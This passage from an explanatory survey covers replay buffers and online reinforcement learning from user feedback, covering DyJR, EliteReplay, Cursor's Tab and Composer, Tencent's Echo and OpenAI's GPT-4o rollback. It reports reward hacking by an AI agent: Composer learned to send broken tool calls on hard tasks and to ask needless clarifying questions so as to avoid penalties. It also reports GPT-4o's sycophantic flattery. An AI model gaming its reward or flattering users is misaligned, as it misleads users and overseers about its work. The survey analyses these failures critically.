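$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\log Z(x)\Big)^2$$

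The best policy makes this zero for every answer, whichever model wrote it. In the earlier two-answer example with $\beta=0.5$, the best policy gives A 35% of the time and B 65%. The log-ratio minus $r/\beta$ is then −0.82 for both answers, and $\log Z$ cancels it exactly. Under the reference policy, the same quantity is 0 for A and −2 for B. The loss pushes these two values together, even if the buffer contains A and B in the wrong proportions.

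This makes old answers usable, though not equally useful. If B never enters the buffer, nothing in the loss sets its probability correctly. The stored reward must also be correct, because it defines the target.

In Bartoldson and colleagues' system, many copies of the model fill the buffer while a separate learner draws from it, favouring recent or high-reward answers. They trained models from Pythia 410M to Qwen 2.5 7B and reported speedups of at least four times over strong baselines, and accuracy stayed high as the data became older. Their tests included preference tuning as well as maths, which makes them more relevant here than most replay experiments. However, the speedup comes partly from generating and training at the same time, not only from replay.

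### Recent answers as an anchor

A buffer that favours high-reward answers may speed up the narrowing of a model's answers, because it repeatedly reinforces the same successful methods. *DyJR* (2026) also stores successful answers, but it penalises the model for becoming less likely to produce them and gives no further reward for them.

At each step, the model generates 4,096 answers to 512 problems. Correct answers enter the buffer, starting with those to the problems the model solves most reliably, up to a limit of 20% of the batch for the first 20 steps and 5% afterwards. They expire after eight steps. Training adds 512 of them to the 4,096 new answers. For each stored token, the penalty depends on $u$, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it:

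$$f(u)=u\log u-(u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2}$$

This comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that never exceeds $\ln2$. The penalty is zero if the probability hasn't changed.

On six maths benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 34.1% with DyJR and 29.8% with GRPO. In a separate comparison, an AI judge grouped 16 solutions to each of 50 problems by mathematical strategy. The starting model used at least two strategies on 78% of the problems, the GRPO model on 12% and the DyJR model on 58%. These counts include strategies that led to wrong answers, so they don't show how much of the variety was useful.

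Average accuracy fell as the window of recent answers grew, from 34.1% with eight steps to 32.9% with 16 and 30.9% with 64. Replacing the recent answers with a fixed reference gave 31.7%. But when the buffer was limited to answers from problems on which all eight attempts had succeeded, extending the window from eight steps to 32 raised accuracy from 30.4% to 31.3%. Few answers met this condition, so having more of them seems to have mattered more than having recent ones.

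### An archive from before training

In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) instead collected all their replay data before training began. Their task was to turn questions into SQL database queries, where several differently structured queries can return the correct result.

The archive started from correct queries that the base model wrote before GRPO training. A second model sorted these by approach and suggested missing approaches. The base model then tried to rewrite an existing query using one of the missing approaches. The archive kept one correct query for each combination of approach and structure, replacing it only when the search found a shorter one. This search covered 1,000 of the 5,000 training questions. During GRPO training, a second loss with a weight of 5% trained the model to imitate queries from the archive.

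The table shows results on BIRD, a set of questions about real databases. The last column counts structurally different correct queries.

| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 128 | Different correct queries in 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the archive first, then GRPO | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of random correct base-model queries | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| GRPO with replay of the archive | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |

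Ordinary GRPO solved 67.9% of problems within 128 attempts and also averaged 3.0 different queries. Showing the model varied solutions before reinforcement learning therefore preserved almost none of that variety, so replay had to continue throughout training. Random queries from the base model produced most of the gain in variety, and the search added the rest. Single-attempt accuracy fell somewhat.

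The extra variety helped with ambiguous questions. The model with archive replay covered both readings of 27.0% of questions with two valid readings within 128 attempts, compared with 4.2% for GRPO and 37.0% for the base model. Although it trained only on SQL, it also solved 35.5% of Math500 problems in one attempt, up from 28.3% for the base model, while three of the four comparison methods fell to 25–27%. Moussa and colleagues suggest that replaying the base model's own answers may also act as rehearsal.

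DyJR's results favour recent answers and EliteReplay's favour old ones, but the two methods use different losses. When a stored token's probability has halved, DyJR's penalty pushes its log-probability up with a gradient of 0.20, before weighting. The gradient peaks at about 0.23 when 30% of the original probability remains, then drops to 0.04 at 1%. EliteReplay's imitation loss has a gradient of 1 throughout. DyJR can therefore slow the decline of an answer that has started to become less likely, but it does little for one that the model has almost stopped producing, which EliteReplay can still make more likely. DyJR's tests of answer age also measured accuracy in maths, while EliteReplay's main tests measured how many of the base model's methods survived. Nobody has compared the two on the same task.

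### Replay in image generators

Image researchers sometimes store old versions of the model instead of its outputs. *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) introduces SSPO, a method for training on good example images without preference pairs. SSPO uses an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to generate a second image for each prompt, and treats that image as the rejected half of a pair. The same checkpoint serves as the reference model.

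One study compared the initial model, the latest checkpoint and a random choice from all earlier checkpoints. The random choice performed about as well as the latest checkpoint and made training more stable. It also keeps the comparison from depending on a single version's mistakes.

An older checkpoint's image isn't always worse, so SSPO checks whether that checkpoint gives the good example image a higher probability than the current model does. If it does, SSPO ignores the generated image and trains the current model only to imitate the good one.

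He, Fu and colleagues (2026) replayed human judgements instead. Their method, SAIL, is unrelated to the language-model method of the same name described earlier. They first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 human preference pairs. In each round that followed, the model generated eight images per prompt, ranked them by the reward implied by its DPO training, and paired the best with the worst. The researchers then mixed human pairs with these new ones at a stated ratio of 0.25.

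The same model generates and judges responses, so the human pairs protect both abilities. The table shows the results of leaving those pairs out of the second round. All three scores are automatic ratings, and higher is better.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 26.49 |
| Round 2 with human pairs | 20.95 | 0.173 | 26.65 |
| Round 2 without human pairs | 20.86 | 0.156 | 26.55 |

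The researchers say performance dropped significantly without human pairs, and they attribute this partly to catastrophic forgetting. The scores show a less dramatic change, since all three were lower than with the mixed version but two still improved on round 1. The researchers also report that images from different random seeds became more alike, which these ratings would not detect.

### What a buffer can preserve by mistake

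The score stored with a sample can become outdated before the sample does. In GRPO, this happens to the advantage even when the reward is perfectly accurate, because the advantage depends on the model's success rate when the sample was generated. Suppose one of eight answers was correct when the model first tried a problem, giving that answer a stored advantage of 2.65. If the model now solves the problem half the time, a new correct answer would have an advantage of only 1, so replay reinforces the old answer more than two and a half times as strongly as it should. Yoo and colleagues don't correct this error, because doing so would require generating the whole group again. They rely on the ten-step limit to contain it.

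Changing preferences cause a larger error. Suppose users who once liked long answers now want short ones. Every fresh pair favours the short answer, but a third of the batch comes from a buffer in which every pair favours the long one. The DPO loss is then lowest when the model predicts that people prefer short answers 67% of the time, when the true figure is 100%. A buffer with a ten-step limit would soon remove this error, but a permanent archive would hold the model at 67% indefinitely. Pooling old preference pairs to train a reward model carries the same risk.

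Buffers can also preserve reward exploits. If one answer in a group of eight gets full marks by exploiting a flaw in the judge, its reward is the same as a rare success would get. Advantage-based priority would replay it more often than the other seven, and a diversity archive might save it as a new approach. For instance, a wrong SQL query can happen to return the right rows from a particular database. EliteReplay keeps the shorter of two queries in the same category, so a shorter wrong query could replace a correct one.

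Fixing the judge doesn't correct the rewards already in the buffer, so developers need to record which version of the judge scored each sample, and rescore or delete the affected samples after a change. Rescoring with a reward model takes much less compute than generating new answers, but replacing human labels requires asking people again.

Storing only prompts avoids most of these problems, because the current model writes the answers and the current judge scores them. Prompts are enough for rehearsal if the model can still sometimes do the old task. However, the model has to generate new answers each time, and stored prompts can't recover a good answer that it has stopped producing.

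## Training on live user feedback

A company that serves a model to many people can use their reactions as the training signal. It doesn't need to hire labellers, and the prompts are the ones users care about. But users react only to what the deployed version shows them, so the company has to release a new version to get feedback on it. The feedback is also incomplete. A programmer who ignores a suggestion may have disliked it or never looked at it, and a bug in accepted code can take weeks to appear. Users also get used to a model's manner, so the same answer can get a different reaction a month later.

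### Cursor Tab and the option of silence

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it; the programmer presses Tab to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company behind Cursor trains this model on users' reactions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

The team wanted fewer unwelcome suggestions. One option was a separate filter that predicts whether the user will accept. GitHub's Copilot had a filter of this kind in 2022, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor put the threshold into the reward instead. In the simplified version that the team published, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

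$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

which beats silence only when $p$ is above 25%. Rewards of $1-\tau$ and $-\tau$ would put the threshold at any chosen $\tau$. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

The training method assumes that the current policy produced the data, so Cursor releases each new version to users to collect the next batch. Each round of release and collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), and nearly all the benefit was in fewer interruptions. For example, if users accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, then for every 100 suggestions it made, rejections would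 have dropped from 70 to about 49 while acceptances stayed at about 30.

The model learns nothing about a suggestion it didn't make, a drawback that these figures don't show. In the simplest version of the method, where the model shows a suggestion with probability $q$, the average update is proportional to $q(1-q)(p-0.25)$. At $q=1\%$ this is about 25 times smaller than at $q=50\%$. If the model has wrongly stopped making suggestions in some situation, or users there have changed their minds, it will learn this slowly.

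### Learning from the code that users keep

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, avoids this problem by recording what the programmer eventually wrote. When the editor requests a completion, the system saves the code just before and just after the cursor. It then waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes those surrounding lines. The code now between them becomes the training target, whether or not the programmer accepted a suggestion. A second language model trims the target to the length of one suggestion, and a verifier discards samples that are inconsistent or unsafe.

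Over five months inside Tencent Cloud, the acceptance rate for the model's code suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A model can raise this rate just by suggesting less, but the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Outside users accepted 37.6% of suggestions, up from 25.0%. The pipeline also produces samples in which the correct completion is empty, and too many of them made the model less likely to suggest anything. With 50,000 samples, one empty sample for every ten others worked best.

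The team kept improving its data processing during those months, so the rise doesn't show what repeated retraining would achieve by itself. When a user accepts a suggestion and doesn't edit it, the training target is also the model's own output, so the model learns to repeat it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick workaround.

### Composer's two exploits

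Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version on a set of benchmarks, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if the tests show no significant regression. The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy, which avoids most of the staleness problems described earlier. The rewards are still noisy enough that training needs large batches.

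Cursor ran A/B tests for Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster. Cursor published no margins of error and didn't say whether these are relative changes or percentage points.

The agent learned two exploits during training. One involved tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so the model learned to send a broken one on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time. Attempting the task then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns nothing. Discarding an example doesn't directly reinforce the broken call, but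 penalizing failed attempts makes attempts less likely and broken calls more likely. On a task with a 90% success rate, attempting earns 0.8 on average, so the model still attempts it. Cursor deliberately included the same option of a safe zero in Tab's reward. Cursor fixed the agent's exploit by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem.

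The other exploit was to ask clarifying questions in place of risky edits. Part of the reward came from the model's edits, so a risky edit could lose reward, while a question left no code to penalise. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward would eventually make another question score worse than an edit, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. The team caught this by monitoring that share, and changed the reward to stabilise it.

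### Are exploits harder to sustain with real users?

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will object, so each exploit becomes a bug report. They add that the reward has to capture what users want. Both exploits arose because it didn't. Users were probably annoyed by the broken tool calls, but their annoyance couldn't affect training because the pipeline had discarded those examples. Engineers, rather than users, caught the needless questions by monitoring edit rates. Real users probably do help a company notice an exploit, but they don't prevent the optimiser from learning it, and they can only object to what they can see. Code with a hidden security flaw may stay in a codebase for months, and the model is rewarded for edits that stay.

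The published metrics also don't measure security, how hard the code is to maintain, or whether programmers now check it less carefully. They don't cover forgetting either, such as a loss of skill in a programming language that few customers use.

Tests before each release should catch some of this, but Cursor describes them as a check on whether the new version is worse than the previous one, which allows a slow decline. If the tests can't reliably detect a drop of less than half a point, twenty releases in a row could pass while losing up to 10 points in total. At one release every five hours, that would take about four days. Testing every version against the same earlier version would reveal the loss, for the same reason that drift has to be measured from $\pi_0$.

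Interaction data has since been used to train a larger model. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceXAI acquired Cursor and launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Cursor says the two companies trained the model jointly, using trillions of tokens of Cursor data that include developers' interactions with agents. Cursor is describing a stored dataset, so its account isn't evidence that training on live feedback works at that scale.

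### The GPT-4o update that testers liked

The best-known failure involving user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that users approved of. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to OpenAI. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

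OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change of weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer beats a flattering one by 0.3 on the primary signal but loses by 0.6 on thumbs. If thumbs carry 30% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.03, and if they carry 40%, the flattering one wins by 0.06. As shown earlier, a weak KL penalty magnifies small gaps like these, so the change could turn a mostly candid model into a mostly flattering one. (These weights are invented; OpenAI's accounts give none.)

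This was ordinary overoptimisation, like that seen earlier in simulated rounds, and the release tests missed it. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive signals from users. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

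OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with personality, honesty and similar issues as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and that it will test specifically for sycophancy. Its rollback was simple because there was only one update to undo. The problem became clear on the Sunday, three days after the release began. In three days, a training loop with a five-hour cycle could release 14 versions, each trained on user reactions to the one before. The company would then have to undo all 14 and discard the feedback it had collected from users who enjoyed the flattery.

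### What a reply can teach

A user's next message contains more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) has the model reassess its original answer after seeing that message, then trains it towards what it would have done with this hindsight. Training on real conversations from WildChat improved scores on standard tests of alignment and instruction following without making other abilities worse.

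Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, object that one user reply can contain several lessons of different scope. For example, a user might ask for a 100-word explanation of inflation, get 300 words, and reply that it is too long, that a cooking comparison would help, and that a birthday poem would be nice too. The length was a failure of the original task, and correcting it should become the model's default. The comparison is a preference other users may not share, and the poem has nothing to do with the first answer.

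Their system has the model split each reply into such parts. One small set of added weights learns the corrections. A second set learns to judge, from the task and the draft answer, whether an optional refinement is worth making. The remaining parts lead to no update. This should stop one person's liking for cooking comparisons from affecting the answers everyone else gets. They report strong results on two benchmarks of user feedback. But the model being trained does the sorting, so it can also be trained on its own misreadings.

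### Nightly lessons over weeks

Few researchers have followed such a loop for long. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran 127 simulated deployments of small Qwen3 models. Those in the main experiments lasted from two weeks to a year. The model attempted 30 tasks each day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted, along with recent examples from earlier nights.

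In an online shopping benchmark, a judge that knew the true outcome raised the score on unseen tasks from 13 to 62 within a week, and the score stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the average was 55 after one week and 27 after two. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since only the other judges gave the model a second try at rejected tasks.)

Kongsilp also trained a separate model to judge attempts from the simulated user's reaction. One version classified polite resignation, such as "thank you so much for trying", as success. Three of the five runs that used this version trained on one to three of these failed attempts on the first night, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day.

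A later version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. It mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at least 90% of their lessons were good. These runs had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the true-outcome judge. The shortage of lessons is an obvious possible cause, and Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

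In a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customers couldn't see the database that showed whether the agent had done its job, so they often thanked it sincerely after it failed. The agent had failed in 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted. The table shows success rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter model before and after 30 days.

| Type of task | Judge knew the true outcome | Judge read the customer's reaction |
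|---|---|---|
| Airline (practised) | 28% → 35% | 25% → 2% |
| Retail (practised) | 11% → 6% | 11% → 3% |
| Telecom (not practised) | 32% → 10% | 33% → 8% |

Interpreting the customers' reactions better wouldn't have helped, because the customers didn't have the information. Cursor's argument about unforgiving users fails in this situation. The left-hand column shows the risk of forgetting. Every lesson there was correct, but about three-quarters came from airline tasks, and the telecom score dropped by two-thirds. Each figure averages three runs on small tests, so changes of less than about 10 points may be noise.

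Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, had more success with repeated rounds of deployment and training. Their models played two text-based puzzle games whose rules they had to discover. After each round, the model wrote down general lessons from its games and was trained to play as if those lessons were in its prompt. Success rates rose from round to round, and performance on an unrelated test of instruction following held up. But the games gave accurate feedback on whether a move hit a wall or reached the goal, so the experiment didn't test training on feedback that is distorted by politeness or missing information.

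### A stable loop need not be a good one

Even with accurate feedback, the loop can settle in a bad place if users adapt to the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose release changes the data that later versions learn from. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that arises while a model with weights $\theta$ is in use, and let $\ell$ be the training loss. Retraining after each release gives

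$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is stable if this step returns the same model, and optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces. The two can differ because retraining selects the next model as though users would keep behaving as they did under the last one. Wolf and colleagues' stable reward model, described earlier, applies the same idea of stability to a judge.

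Suppose a chatbot can be candid or flattering, and that the share of answers users like depends on what they are used to.

| Users are used to | Candid answers liked | Flattering answers liked |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | 70% | 80% |
| Flattery | 40% | 55% |

Flattery gets a higher score than candour in both rows, so retraining makes the chatbot flattering and keeps it that way. Once users have adapted, they like 55% of answers, but they would have liked 70% if the chatbot had stayed candid. A short A/B test before the switch compares the two figures in the top row and favours flattery. A short test after the switch compares the two in the bottom row and favours flattery again. The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. To discover the mistake, the company would have to keep separate groups of users on each version until they had adapted, and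 then compare 70% with 55%.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example with exact solutions. A feature $X$ equals 1 or −1, and the outcome is "yes" with probability $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ is the influence of the prediction itself. The model predicts $\tfrac12+\theta X$ and is scored by squared error. Retraining converges to $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, while the optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the stable model gives "yes" a probability of 77% when $X=1$, which exactly matches the true rate. The optimal model predicts 90%, which raises the true rate only to 80%. Its average squared error is still lower (0.170 against 0.179), because outcomes closer to certain are easier to predict. "Optimal" here means best by the developer's own measure, and a model can score well on that measure by making people more predictable.

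As with Wolf and colleagues' reward models, retraining doesn't always converge. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives $\varepsilon<\gamma/L$ as a sufficient condition for convergence to a single stable point, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the data can move for a given change in the weights, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change. Neural network losses generally have no such minimum curvature, so the guarantee doesn't cover language models.

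*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) adds a regularisation term to the loss so that retraining settles at the optimum instead. In the example above, subtracting $\varepsilon\theta^2$ from the loss would do this. But the developer has to know $\varepsilon$, and measuring it takes experiments that last long enough for people to react.
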